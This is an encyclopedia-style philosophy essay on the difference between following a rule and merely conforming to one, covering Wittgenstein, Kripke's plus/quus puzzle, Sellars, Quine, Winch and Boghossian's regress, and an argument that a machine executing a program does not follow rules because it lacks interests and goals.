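# Rule-following and autonomy: whether following a rule requires reasons, interests and goals

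## Following a rule and merely conforming to it

Following a rule means doing what one takes it to require because the rule requires it, whereas conforming to a rule only means doing what it requires, whatever the explanation. A planet moves as the laws of motion describe, and a pocket calculator gives the answers that arithmetic requires, but many philosophers deny that either follows a rule. On the usual view, a child working through an addition exercise does follow one. Most of the disagreement about rule-following is about what it means to do something because a rule requires it.

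One argument that machines do not follow rules is that following a rule means having it as one's reason, that only a creature with interests and goals of its own has reasons, and that a machine executing a program has none. Evaluating this argument requires distinctions that philosophers drew for other purposes, mostly in debates about arithmetic and language.

### The pupil who adds 2

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) describes a pupil who has learned to write down the natural numbers. His teacher then trains him to continue other series when given orders of the form "+n", so that for "+2" he writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. He passes exercises and tests up to 1000, but when asked to continue past that point, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

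When the teacher protests, the pupil does not see the problem. He says that he went on in the same way, and that he thought this was how he was meant to do it. Repeating the old examples does not help, because he agrees with them all. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands the order "+2" as other people would understand an order to go up in twos as far as 1000, then in fours as far as 2000, with the step growing by 2 again after each further thousand. He compares the pupil to someone who responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

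Up to 1000, the pupil's answers are the same as those of a pupil who adds 2 throughout. They fit both rules, and they fit indefinitely many others that diverge only later, at 2000 or at a million. A longer test would rule out some of these rules but not all of them. The correct answers also don't show that he was following any rule, since he might have memorized some five hundred numerals.

Saying that the teacher meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000 does not settle the matter, because the series has no end and she cannot have had every step in mind. If she says she meant something general, such as "always write the next number but one", the question is still what follows from that sentence at each stage. Wittgenstein allows that she knew all along what should come after 1000, provided this means only that she would have said "1002" if someone had asked. A man might claim in the same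 way that he would have jumped into the water if someone had fallen in.

### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned the pupil into a general puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the most widely discussed commentary on these passages. Suppose that Jones has never yet added numbers as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic proposes that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls "quus":

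- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
- x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum Jones has ever done fits quus as well as plus. If she meant quus, she ought to answer 5 to keep using the word as she always has.

Kripke asks which fact about Jones makes this false, though he does not expect anyone to believe it. The sceptic grants her a perfect memory and full access to her mind and past behaviour, so she lacks no evidence. If she still cannot find such a fact, the sceptic concludes that there is none. And if no fact made it true that she meant plus yesterday, none makes it true that she means plus today.

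A general instruction for adding that she once gave herself would not settle what she means, because the sceptic can offer a deviant reading of its words or symbols too. A more serious candidate is her dispositions, on the view that she means plus because she would give the sum if asked. Boghossian (1989) explains Kripke's two main objections to this view in *The Rule-Following Considerations*. The first is that there is no end to the truths about how she ought to use "plus", while her dispositions are those of a finite being. A quus-like function that departs from addition only at numbers too big for her brain would match them all. The second is that a disposition settles at most what she will answer, not what she should answer. People also make systematic mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if her dispositions fixed her rule, 28 would be correct.

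Simon Blackburn resisted the objection from finitude. He pointed out that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though nobody could get it there intact, so perhaps Jones has dispositions for sums she will never reach. Boghossian later answered, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that the glass could break there while remaining the glass it is. Jones, however, might need a brain the size of the universe to answer the huge sums. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this makes her a potential world champion now.

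Kripke puts two conditions on any solution. The fact about Jones must single out plus rather than quus, and it must show how she is justified in answering 125. The first condition concerns what fixes the rule she follows, and the second concerns how that rule guides her. Commentators disagree about how much the demand for justification involves. Boghossian takes it to require little more than that a theory of meaning account for the fact that words have conditions of correct use. Martin Kusch thinks that the state of meaning addition has to guide and instruct the speaker, who can cite it to justify what she says. Jason Bridges places the whole puzzle in the theory of explanations that cite people's reasons. A theory could explain what fixes the rule without explaining how the rule guides her. If neurologists found a state of Jones's brain that corresponded to addition and to no rival function,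 one could still ask whether she answers 125 because of the rule or whether the state simply produces the answer.

Guidance does not seem to be a special feeling either. Wittgenstein lists several cases of being guided: being led blindfolded by the hand across a playing field, being dragged along by force, responding to a dance partner's slightest pressure, going wherever a friend goes while deep in conversation, and walking along a field-track. The cases resemble one another, but he finds no experience common to them all. Someone who copies a doodle notices nothing remarkable at the time, and feels that there must have been some further influence only when he later asks himself what being guided consisted in.

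Kripke's Wittgenstein answers the sceptic by appealing to the community. (The name usually refers to the position Kripke found in the text, which may not be Wittgenstein's own.) He concedes that no fact about Jones alone makes it true that she means plus. But other people may properly say that she does, as long as her answers agree with theirs often enough and even her mistakes look like failed additions. Critics reply that this still assumes facts about correctness. If there are no facts about what accords with a rule, they argue, there are none about when it is proper to say that Jones means plus.

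Scholars also disagree about whether Wittgenstein himself tied rules to communities. Malcolm (1989), in *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules*, holds that he did, and that a signpost would cease to be a signpost if people did not quietly agree on how to take it. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker see nothing incoherent in a solitary person having a rule that no one else shares. They hold that a rule itself determines what accords with it, and that it is a mistake to insert a community's agreement between the rule and what accords with it.

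### Conforming, pattern-governed behaviour and following

Creatures often behave in ways that fit a rule, and not by accident, without having any idea of the rule. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars reached this middle ground through a regress argument. In *Some Reflections on Language Games*, Sellars (1954) asks the reader to suppose that learning a language is learning to obey its rules. A rule for using a word is a sentence in a language in which one can talk about that word. To obey the rule, the learner must already understand that language, and so must already have learned to obey its rules in turn, which means that nobody could ever begin.

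But a competent speaker's conformity is not a coincidence either. Sellars uses the honeybee's dance to illustrate a case between following a rule and conforming to it by coincidence. A bee returning from a clover field makes a series of turns and wiggles from which other bees can find the flowers. Each movement occurs because of its place in the whole dance, even though the bee neither intends the dance nor has any conception of it. This is possible because bees whose wiring produced the pattern did better than those whose wiring did not, and present-day bees have inherited that wiring.

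Sellars called such behaviour pattern-governed. His 1974 definition, which the blog post *Sellars on Following a Rule* reproduces, includes how the behaviour is learned. Reinforcement strengthens the tendency to produce behaviour that fits the pattern and weakens the tendency to produce behaviour that does not. A toddler acquires the pattern this way when her parents smile at her for saying "red" at a tomato and correct her for saying it at a cucumber. To follow a rule in the full sense, an agent must also have the rule itself in mind and act with the intention of meeting it. Sellars described this as playing both a game and a "metagame" to which the rules of the first game belong.

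In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, W. V. Quine (1970) instead distinguishes rules that *fit* behavior from rules that *guide* it. He imagines two systems of English grammar that have different rules but generate exactly the same infinite set of sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English by one system, boys at another school learn it by the other, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the half who learned it. For Quine, a rule fits behavior if it describes it truly, and guides behavior if it is a cause of it. He adds that a rule guides only someone who knows it and can state it. By that standard, neither system guides native speakers of English, though both fit their speech.

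As with Wittgenstein's pupil before he reached 1000, nobody could tell from the schoolboys' sentences which rules they had learned. The difference is in how they came to produce the sentences. Quine was arguing against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that native speakers implicitly have one particular system of rules in mind. If one grammar divides the string ABC into AB and C, and an equivalent grammar divides it into A and BC, Quine wanted to know what would make one division the speaker's own. He allowed that there might be an answer, but thought it would have to appeal to further observable dispositions, such as which transformations or inferences speakers accept, and he complained that nobody had said which. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky met the challenge, but argues that he did not.

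In Sellars's middle case, unlike Chomsky's, a history of selection or training explains why behaviour fits the rule, and the speaker needs no rule in their head. Philosophers disagree about how much human speech this case covers. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argue that the later Wittgenstein gave up the idea that speakers follow rules of language because he could find no satisfactory account of how such rules guide them. *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game* (Child 2024) defends both the idea and the older reading, on which Wittgenstein kept it. If Glüer and Wikforss are right about language, the distinction between following a rule and conforming to it applies within ordinary human life, and a good deal of competent talk merely conforms, as the bee's behaviour does.

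### Four test cases

A planet clearly conforms to a law without following it. Quine allows that bodies "obey" the law of falling bodies, but only in the sense that the law truly describes them, and the same goes for orbits. Nothing trained the planet, and no process eliminated planets that strayed. The planet also cannot make a mistake. If it departed from its predicted path, astronomers would look for an unseen body or revise the law.

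Suppose a woman who knows nothing of chess is dusting a board on which two friends have left a game. She lifts a knight and happens to put it down on an empty square, two squares along and one across. She has conformed to the rule for knights, and she could easily have violated it, which the planet could not. The possibility of error is therefore not enough for rule-following. Child observes that chess has the rules it has because people play according to them, and that the same pieces could have been used for another game or for none. The woman's "move" is legal only within a practice she takes no part in, and one might well say that she has only shifted a piece of wood, not made a move.

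The calculator that shows 125 for 68 + 57 is harder to classify. Its output conforms to arithmetic because engineers chose and tested its circuits to make it do so. That is close to pattern-governed behaviour, with the engineers playing the role that natural selection played for the bee. But Sellars had in mind creatures that evolve or learn, and whether the stored program also *guides* the machine is a further question.

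In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* (part VI, §41), Wittgenstein imagines a cave-man who amuses himself by drawing regular sequences of dashes and dots on the wall of his cave. An onlooker could write down a formula for the sequence, but Wittgenstein comments that the cave-man is not following the general expression of a rule. Unlike a planet, the cave-man acts on purpose and enjoys what he does, yet the regularity of his drawing is still not enough. On Malcolm's view of rules, he would lack a setting of teaching, testing and correcting. Baker and Hacker allow solitary rule-followers, so they cannot object to his solitude as such. They can say that he does not treat any pattern as a standard, so a stray extra dot would be a change and not a mistake. If one day he rubbed out a dot because it did not belong, it would be much less clear that he was not following a rule.

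### Reasons for acting

Rubbing out the dot *because it did not belong* looks like acting for a reason, but "reason" has several uses that are easy to confuse. If a driver stops at a stop sign on an empty road and is asked why, she mentions the sign. Philosophers often call this her motivating reason, the consideration that counts, for her, in favour of stopping and on which she acts. If pranksters put the sign up overnight and no law requires anyone to stop there, her motivating reason is the same, although the traffic rules do not in fact favour stopping. If a cyclist hidden by a hedge is also about to cross, he is an excellent reason for her to stop, usually called a "normative" reason, but she does not know he is there, so he is not why she stops.

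If instead her engine dies at the sign, the dead engine causes the car to stop, but it isn't a reason she acts on. Wittgenstein draws a similar contrast in discussing reading. People typically establish a causal connection by experiment, observing what regularly occurs together, whereas a reader who is asked why she read out a certain word justifies it by pointing to the letters on the page. To act for a reason in this sense is to act on something one takes to support the act. The driver need not have rehearsed her reason beforehand, though philosophers dispute whether someone who follows a rule "blindly", in Wittgenstein's word, still acts for a reason.

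Acting for a reason differs from merely being caused to act, though a reason may well be a cause too. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the reason for which someone acts must also cause the act; otherwise it would be only one of several reasons she had. But a reason can cause an act without being the reason for which she acts. A nervous learner driver might see a stop sign, remember that the rule requires her to stop, and panic at the thought, so that her foot jerks onto the brake. Her grasp of the rule caused her to stop, and stopping conforms to the rule, but the rule's requirement was not her reason for stopping. Davidson later despaired of specifying how a thought must cause a movement for someone to be acting for a reason.

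## The argument from rules to reasons and interests

The nervous learner driver braked because she thought of the rule, but she was not following it. One argument that machines do not follow rules builds on cases like hers. It has four premises:

1. The guidance premise: if something follows a rule, the rule helps to explain what it does.
2. The reason premise: when a rule explains what its follower does, it explains it by being the follower's reason, and not merely by being a cause.
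3. The interest premise: only a creature with interests and goals of its own acts for reasons.
4. The machine premise: a machine executing a program has no interests or goals of its own.

Therefore, a machine executing a program does not follow rules. When its output is what a rule requires, it only conforms to the rule.

To see that the conclusion follows, suppose that a calculator does follow the rule for addition when it shows 125 for 68 + 57. By the guidance premise, the rule helps to explain why it shows 125. By the reason premise, the rule is the calculator's reason for showing it, so the calculator acts for a reason. By the interest premise, it must then have interests and goals of its own, but by the machine premise it has none. If the premises are true, the calculator wasn't following the rule after all, and nothing in this reasoning is special to calculators. Let F stand for "follows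 a rule", G for "does something the rule helps to explain", R for "has the rule as its reason", I for "has interests and goals of its own", and M for "is a machine executing a program". The argument then has this form:

- F → G
- (F and G) → R
- R → I
- M → not I
- Therefore, M → not F.

This form is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must deny at least one premise. Kripke's Wittgenstein would deny the guidance premise, since for him it is enough that Jones's answers agree with other people's, whether or not the rule explains them. Quine's definition of guidance does not require the rule to be the follower's reason. Crispin Wright, whose view Child discusses, holds that at the most basic level people follow rules without reasons. One could also accept that rule-following requires reasons but hold that something might have reasons without caring about anything. Someone who denies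 only the machine premise can accept everything the argument implies about rule-following.

### Where the wording matters

An argument with a valid form can still fail if a word changes meaning between premises, and "interest" easily does. In one sense, a tree has an interest in rain because drought is bad for it, even though the tree doesn't care about anything. If the premise about interests is about caring, a defender who shows that nothing is good or bad for a calculator must also show that something with no welfare cannot care about anything.

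The "and" in "interests and goals" also affects what the defender has to prove. If acting for reasons requires both, she only has to show that machines lack one. She could grant that a chess program has the goal of winning but deny that it has any interests. If either is enough, she has to show that machines lack both.

The reason premise has to specify that the reason is the *follower's*. The rule for addition helps explain why the calculator shows 125, since it was the engineers' reason for choosing circuits that give that answer. Without the word "follower's", the calculator would satisfy both the guidance premise and the reason premise.

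The argument treats interests and goals as necessary for following rules, not as sufficient. A cat has interests, but it doesn't follow the rules of chess. The argument also doesn't exclude everyone who executes a program, since a clerk who works through one with pencil and paper still has interests. If engineers built a machine with interests and goals of its own, the argument would leave open whether it follows rules.

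### Kant on acting from the conception of laws

The contrast behind the guidance and reason premises goes back at least to Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant writes that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its conception of laws (4:412, the volume and page in the standard German edition). The older translation, in Lumen Learning's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, uses "conception", while the newer one, in Pomona College's *Kant on the Will, Again* (2023), uses "representation". In both, acting on a conception of laws is acting on principles, and Kant calls the capacity to do this the will. Because deriving actions from laws takes reason, he identifies the will with practical reason.

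Suppose a woman accepts that people should keep their promises, remembers promising to return a book today, and concludes that she should return it. The rule about promises is one of her premises, whereas a planet moves according to the law of gravitation without reasoning from it.

In this passage, Kant distinguishes things that merely work by laws from things that act on a conception of laws. Sellars's bee, whose behaviour is pattern-governed, doesn't fit neatly into either group. Kant's requirement that the agent derive the action from the law would exclude the bee from the second group, but it would also exclude many people who follow rules without deriving anything, unless "derive" can cover what they would say if someone asked.

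Kant provides less support for the interest premise. He says that human beings have impulses that do not always agree with reason, but he also describes a being whose reason infallibly determines its will. Such a being would choose only what reason recognises as good, and would act on its conception of laws without any inclination moving it. If "interests" means inclinations or needs, this passage counts against the premise. Kant has a separate account of *taking* an interest in an action, and a defender of the premise would have to rely on something closer to that.

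### Winch and the trained dog

The British philosopher Peter Winch similarly distinguished conditioning from rule-following in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). He held that nobody is following a rule unless it makes sense to say that they have made a mistake. In his second chapter, he imagines a man who trains his dog to balance a lump of sugar on its nose and not to eat it until he gives the word. If the dog snaps too early, the man will naturally say that it did the trick incorrectly. Winch thinks this way of talking applies human standards to the dog by analogy. The man, not the dog, decides what counts as doing the same thing again.

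Winch compares the dog with a person who continues the series of natural numbers beyond 100. Both act as they do because of past training, but he thinks "because" means something different in each case. Training has conditioned the dog to respond in a certain way, whereas the person knows from what he was taught how to continue correctly. Winch also holds that understanding how to act honestly involves understanding what it would be to act dishonestly. He concludes that behaviour which comes from understanding always has an alternative that the rule-follower could choose and would recognise as different.

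A calculator with a faulty circuit is in much the same position as the dog. If it shows 115 for 68 + 57, its owner will call this a mistake, but its makers and users apply that standard to it. Following a rule depends on whether the error is an error by the agent's own standards.

*Winch on Following a Rule* objects to Winch's treatment of animals and cites the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi on Pavlov's experiments. Polanyi observed that a conditioned dog does not jump and snap at the bell as if it were food. He argued that the dog has learned to expect something by recognising a sign of it. If he is right, Winch was too quick to describe a trained animal as simply responding to a stimulus. A dog that expects food can also be wrong, because the food may not come. But being wrong about what will happen is different from breaking a rule, and Polanyi's observation doesn't show that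 a dog treats eating the sugar too early as incorrect, since the dog may only expect a scolding.

The same critique includes the example of birds in a flock, which behave as if they followed simple rules, such as keeping a constant distance from their neighbours, though nobody trained them. This counts against the view that animal behaviour fits rules only when people have trained it to. But it is compatible with the distinction between conforming to a rule and following one, because the rule an observer abstracts from the birds' flight may play no part in how they fly.

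Winch used rules to account for all meaningful human behaviour. *Rules and Social Behavior in Peter Winch* examines the problems with this account and reformulates his notion of a rule in terms of intention. The argument about machines does not need Winch's general claim, because even if people do many meaningful things without following a rule, the rule may still be their reason for acting when they do follow one.

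### The rule as something one can cite

Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker state the reason premise more directly. In *Rules, Grammar and Necessity* (1985), they say that someone who follows a rule can use it to explain, justify and correct what he does. This rests on a reading of Wittgenstein that Hacker summarises in *Wittgenstein* (2019). On this reading, nobody can follow a rule without knowing and understanding it. A rule is a reason for acting, and it justifies an action without compelling it. The follower need not think of the rule while he acts, as long as he cites it afterwards as his reason, or would cite it if challenged.

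Suppose an experienced chess player slides her bishop along a diagonal without thinking about the rules. If a child asks why she didn't move it straight ahead, she will say that bishops only move diagonally. If she notices she has put it on a square of the wrong colour, she will take the move back for the same reason. The woman who moved a knight while dusting would say, if challenged, that she was dusting. Both conformed to the rules of chess without having a rule in mind, but they differ in that only the player would cite a rule to explain her move.

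This test is too strict if citing a rule means stating it. Child recalls coming across the phrase "Cometh the hour, cometh the caring people of Chicago" and knowing at once that it was wrong, though he could not say why. He later worked out that "cometh" is a singular form. He argues that he was following the rule all along, since he treated one use as correct and the other as incorrect. Winch agrees that a person may apply a rule he cannot formulate. The test should therefore accept "you can't say that" as a way of citing the rule, even from someone who can say nothing more.

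People might also make up their reasons afterwards. A player might move her bishop at random and then mention the rule to save face. *Two Orders of Things* (Queloz 2017) reconstructs Wittgenstein's view of what people do when they give their reasons. What a person truthfully gives as her reason is ordinarily what others *call* her reason, with exceptions for insincerity and self-deception. She is not reporting an inner process that she is well placed to observe. On this view, the rule was not the reason for the player's move, because she is not being truthful when she mentions it.

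Truthfulness then matters a great deal. Engineers could easily build a calculator that displays "because addition requires it" after every answer. Those are the right words, but it is hard to see what it would mean for the calculator to be truthful or insincere in displaying them.

### Does the reason premise need reasons to be different from causes?

Many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein held that reasons are not causes. Abraham Melden argued that a reason is logically connected to the action it is a reason for, whereas a cause must be logically independent of its effect. Donald Davidson replied that causes and effects are events, and that one event causes another however we describe them. The same two events can have logically connected descriptions as well as physical ones, so a reason can also be a cause.

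Wittgenstein's own argument was that people can only form hypotheses about what causes their actions, but are not expected to guess at their reasons. Nathan Hauthaler reconstructs this as the argument that people know their reasons with certainty and their causes only by conjecture, so reasons are not causes. That inference is invalid, because a woman may be certain who her father is and only guess who a masked man is, even if the masked man is her father. Queloz replies that Wittgenstein meant that a sincere statement of one's reason helps to settle what the reason was, while no statement settles what the cause was. On this reading, the argument is not about how confident people feel. Severin Schroeder objects that people sometimes know a cause immediately, as when someone startled by a light can say at once what startled her. Queloz answers that such cases are too rare to make reasons and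 causes alike in general.

The argument about machines doesn't depend on who is right. The reason premise is that a rule must be *more than* a cause of what its follower does, and Davidson could accept that. Both sides agree that the rule was not the panicking learner driver's reason.

### Hacker on the purposes of machines

Part of the case for the machine premise comes from Hacker's essay *Men, minds and machines* (1990). He holds that many expressions apply literally or primarily only to human beings and creatures that behave like them. He puts the verbs in quotation marks in the claims that chess machines "beat" masters and that computers "calculate". In his view, machines and their parts do have purposes and functions, which are the ones people designed them to fulfil.

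A thermostat has the purpose of keeping a room warm, but the manufacturer gave it this purpose, and the people in the room want to be warm. Having a purpose of this kind is not enough for having a goal of one's own. But a designed purpose does not rule out other goals. A farmer might have a child so that someone will take over the farm, and the child will still have her own goals, which may not include farming. The machine premise therefore also needs the claim that a machine has *only* the purposes its makers or users give it.

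Hacker also connects the word "mind" with the intellect and the will, and remarks that having a mind to do something means being inclined or tempted to do it. A defender of the interest premise would still have to show that nobody can have a rule as their reason unless they are inclined towards something.

Wittgenstein never sets the argument out in this form, and he does not derive a conclusion about machines from their lack of interests and goals. *Robots and Rule-following* (2004) credits him with a different argument, that no machine could be intelligent without the appropriate history. If intelligence depends on history, a machine with the right history might be intelligent regardless of its interests and goals.

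Child also reaches a conclusion about machines without mentioning interests. He describes a parrot or a machine that produces the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on past 1000 with no sense that 1002 is right and 1004 wrong. It has no reason for producing 1002, he says, so it conforms to the rule without following it. His argument requires only the guidance and reason premises, plus the claim that the machine does not understand the rule. But Child stipulates this lack of understanding, so he shows that such a machine would not be following the rule but leaves open whether every machine is like this.

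### A claim about meaning or about what the capacity depends on

One can read the first three premises as claims about what "following a rule" means. On this conceptual reading, saying that a thing with no interests follows rules is like saying that a bachelor has a wife. Wittgenstein similarly denies, in §360 of the *Investigations*, that "a machine surely cannot think" is an empirical statement, on the grounds that we only say of human beings and what is like them that they think. Hacker holds more generally that no scientific discovery can settle the a priori questions of philosophy, any more than a discovery in physics can settle an a priori question in mathematics.

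Evidence for the conceptual reading would come from how competent speakers use the words and what they would say about unusual cases. People readily say that a computer follows instructions, which is a difficulty for this reading. Defenders can reply that this is an extended use, as when someone says that a plant "wants" more light. They then need a way to tell extended uses from ordinary ones without assuming that machines lack interests. They could ask whether speakers would also say the things that usually go with following a rule, for example that the computer changed its mind about its answer because the rule required a different one.

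On a substantive reading, the premises describe what the capacity to follow rules depends on, much as combustion depends on oxygen. Whether following rules depends on having interests is then an empirical question, which reflecting on the meanings of words can't settle. Relevant evidence would include studies of animals, of people with brain injuries, and of how children come to correct themselves. Suppose doctors found a patient who had lost all her wants and concerns but still corrected her sums because they were wrong. On the substantive reading, she would be a counterexample to the premise that reasons depend on interests. On the conceptual reading, the question would be whether to describe her this way at all, since a defender of the premise might say that correcting the sums shows that she cares about getting them right.

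Someone might also mix the two readings, taking the first three premises to be true by the meaning of the words but the machine premise to be an ordinary generalisation about the machines people have built so far. The argument would then show only that none of those machines follows rules. To show that no machine executing a program *could* follow a rule, a defender of the argument would need to show that such a machine could not have interests and goals of its own, and Hacker's observation about designed purposes does not establish this.

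## Whether a rule must be the follower's reason

### Causes of the wrong kind

The case for the reason premise rests on cases like the panicking learner driver, in which someone does what a rule requires because of the rule, but without following it. Davidson gave a similar example in 1973. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and the thought that he only has to let go unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, because the right mental states cause the right movement in the wrong way.

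A rule can also help to explain what someone does when the rule is another person's. Boghossian (2012), in *Blind Rule-Following*, discusses the rule of answering every email as soon as it arrives. Suppose a malicious scientist thinks his colleague should follow this rule, and programs the colleague's brain to make him answer emails at once, like a zombie. The rule helps to explain the replies, since the scientist would have programmed something different if he had accepted a different rule. Boghossian allows that the colleague's brain might be following the rule, but denies that the colleague is.

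He concludes that a person follows a rule in doing something only if the rule is his reason for doing it. The person must have accepted the rule in some way, and his acceptance must both explain what he does and *rationalize* it, that is, make sense of it from his point of view. He acts correctly, relative to the rule, if he does what it prescribes in the circumstances it mentions. An act can be rationalized without being justified. For example, a gambler may bet on black after a long run of reds because he accepts the rule that black is then due. The rule is bad and the bet is unjustified, but the bet makes sense given that he accepts the rule. So the reason premise does not require the rule to be a good one.

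Dropping the requirement that the rule rationalize the act leaves a weaker notion of rule-following, which Boghossian calls subpersonal. In this sense a calculator follows the rule for addition, because the rule its programmers built in explains its answers. But he says it doesn't follow the rule as a person does, because it doesn't act for reasons. He treats this as obvious and doesn't argue for it.

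Wittgenstein describes another kind of failure in §237 of the *Investigations*. A man moves one point of a pair of compasses along a line while the other point draws a second line. He keeps changing the opening of the compasses, apparently with great precision, and watches the first line all the time as if it settled what he should do. Onlookers see no regularity in these changes and cannot learn his way of following the line. Wittgenstein suggests that one might say the line seems to intimate to the man which way to go, but is not a rule.

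The causes of this man's movements need not be deviant. He moves his hand deliberately, he attends to the line, and if someone asked why he had widened the compasses, he might well point to the line. But nothing would count as his opening them too wide. Having something as one's reason is therefore not enough to make it a rule, even if following a rule requires having the rule as one's reason.

### Intending to comply

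The simplest way to satisfy the reason premise is the intentional account, on which someone follows a rule if she intends to act in accordance with it and acts on that intention. Boghossian credits Crispin Wright with this answer to Kripke. Wright pointed out that people ordinarily take intentions to be general. A man's intention to answer every email as soon as it arrives, for example, already covers emails nobody has written yet.

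The account handles many cases well. The woman who moved a knight while dusting had no intention about chess, and a planet has no intentions at all, so neither counts as following a rule. On this account, people can also follow a rule without conforming to it. A man has not given up his rule if his spam filter hides an email from him, or if he hits the wrong key and deletes his reply. The account also distinguishes following a rule from being open to criticism under one. Boghossian imagines a roulette player, Nora, who bets all her money on 36 because she has a hunch that it will come up. Her belief is irrational by the rules of evidence, but she need not have been following any rule when she formed it.

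Intending to comply isn't always enough, however. Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, describes a man stranded on a desert island who intends to jump three times if the President is in the White House. He has no way of finding out, so he tosses a coin, and when it comes up the right way he jumps. If the President happens to be there, the man's intention explains why he jumped, but not why he jumped when the President was in the White House, since that was luck.

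It doesn't seem to be necessary either. A conscientious tourist follows local customs by consulting a guidebook, but the locals follow the same customs without consulting anything. Yamada thinks philosophers have taken the tourist as their model and then imagined that the locals have a guidebook in their heads. Boghossian has a related worry about moral rules, which people follow even though it is controversial whether the rules they use are Kantian, consequentialist or a confused mixture. If people intended to comply with these rules, one would expect them to know more precisely what the rules were. A defender could reply that such intentions are tacit, but Boghossian notes that nobody has yet developed this idea satisfactorily.

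Kripke had another reason for rejecting the account. He assumed that thoughts, including intentions, get their contents from rules that the thinker follows. Forming an intention would then require already following rules, which on this account requires already having an intention. Boghossian replies that people have no access to the symbols their brains might use to encode thoughts, so they cannot be following rules for using those symbols in any sense that gives them reasons. He concludes that thoughts must get their contents in some other way. *Rule-Following II* (Reiland 2024) agrees that the demand for guidance applies to speaking a language, which people do intentionally, but not to mental representation in general.

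### The regress of inferences

Wright (2012) distinguishes two questions, how I can tell which rule I follow and how I can tell what that rule requires of me here. Kripke's sceptic, with his plus and quus, presses the question of which rule it is. Boghossian's main objection to the intentional account arises even if that is settled. Suppose a man certainly has the email rule and no deviant variant of it. The rule is conditional, since it requires a reply only when an email has arrived. To act on it, he seems to need three thoughts, however fleeting:

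- Intention: whenever I receive an email, answer it immediately.
- Premise: this is an email I have just received.
- Conclusion: answer it immediately.

Moving from the intention and the premise to the conclusion is an inference. Boghossian holds that to infer is to follow a rule, here roughly "From 'if C, do A' and C, conclude 'do A'". On the intentional account, following this rule also consists in intending to comply with it and acting on that intention. Because the inference rule is also conditional, the man must recognise that his intention and premise have the form it mentions, and infer that he is to draw the conclusion. That second inference needs a rule, which he must again intend to follow, and so on, so he would have to complete infinitely many inferences before he could answer one email.

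Lewis Carroll described a similar regress in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but not yet that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant that if the first two statements are true, the third must be true. The Tortoise grants it, has Achilles write it down as a further premise, and still asks why he must accept the conclusion. Achilles can only add another conditional, which the Tortoise also accepts without accepting the conclusion. Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, draws the lesson that anyone moved by a deductive argument must rely on a rule of inference that is not among its premises.

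Boghossian reads Carroll as raising a problem about how to justify rules of inference. Boghossian's own problem is how anyone can follow such a rule at all, and it arises for bad rules as much as for good ones. Someone who habitually reasons "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained" has to apply this fallacious rule to each new case, just as a logician has to apply a valid one.

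He states the difficulty as five claims that cannot all be true:

1. People can follow rules.
2. Following a rule consists in acting on one's acceptance of it.
3. Accepting a rule consists in having an intention, or a similar mental state, with the general rule as its content.
4. Acting on such a state in particular circumstances involves an inference.
5. Inferring involves following a rule.

Boghossian at first thinks it most plausible to deny that accepting a rule consists in such a state. Accepting a rule would then be a disposition to conform to it. He rejects this view for Kripke's reasons, which are that people's dispositions are finite and include dispositions to make mistakes. He also adds a reason of his own. Suppose a woman accepts that one may infer *q* from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*", and is about to draw such a conclusion when the phone rings. Her acceptance of the rule makes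 sense of her disposition to draw the conclusion. Since nothing can make sense of itself, her acceptance cannot be that disposition. Assigning the inference to a mechanism in her brain does not help. If the mechanism's state has the rule as its content, applying the rule takes another inference. If it does not, the state is another disposition.

This leaves him with what he calls an antinomy, since people must be able to follow rules if they are to reason at all. The only way out he sees is that a general rule can be someone's reason without any inference, and that this cannot be analysed further. He is not sure that this makes sense, but he never gives up the reason premise. The regress is about how a rule comes to be someone's reason in a particular case, and if it works, this cannot always happen by her inferring what the rule requires.

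### Ways of stopping the regress

Other philosophers think the regress stops sooner. According to Reiland, Alexander Miller denies that the man with the email rule has to infer anything. On Miller's view, the man moves from his intention and premise to his conclusion by a causal transition that the rule mediates and that custom, practice and training sustain. The worry is that this seems like something that merely happens to the man. Miller replies that this is a worry about deviant causal chains, and that training ensures the transition happens in the right way. Reiland objects that the man takes his intention and premise to *support* his conclusion, and that a transition could happen in the right way without his doing so.

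Reiland prefers to deny that inferring always involves following a rule. Someone who knows that the bakery closes on Sundays and that today is Sunday concludes that it is closed today. She takes what she knows to support this conclusion, but it seems excessive to say that she also appeals to a rule about all arguments of the same form. Boghossian would object that the reasons for a deductive step are essentially general, so she can't reason deductively without such a rule. It isn't obvious that he is right. Any argument of the same form would be equally good, but that may not be part of her reason for accepting the conclusion. If it isn't, the man can apply his email rule by inference without starting the regress.

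*What Is It to Follow a Rule?* defends the intentional account. It proposes that people have a built-in mental mechanism that responds to the structure of a thought, so that someone who thinks "if C, do A" and then "C" moves on to "do A" without consulting a rule. This movement is an inference because of its place in a basic practice of inferring. The proposal uses ideas from game theory, which *Rules as constitutive practices defined by correlated equilibria* (2025) applies to Kripke's puzzle. In a correlated equilibrium, nobody gains by departing from what a shared signal recommends as long as everyone else complies. On this view, Jones means addition by "plus" because she takes part in a practice of adding in which answers like 5 are not part of the equilibrium.

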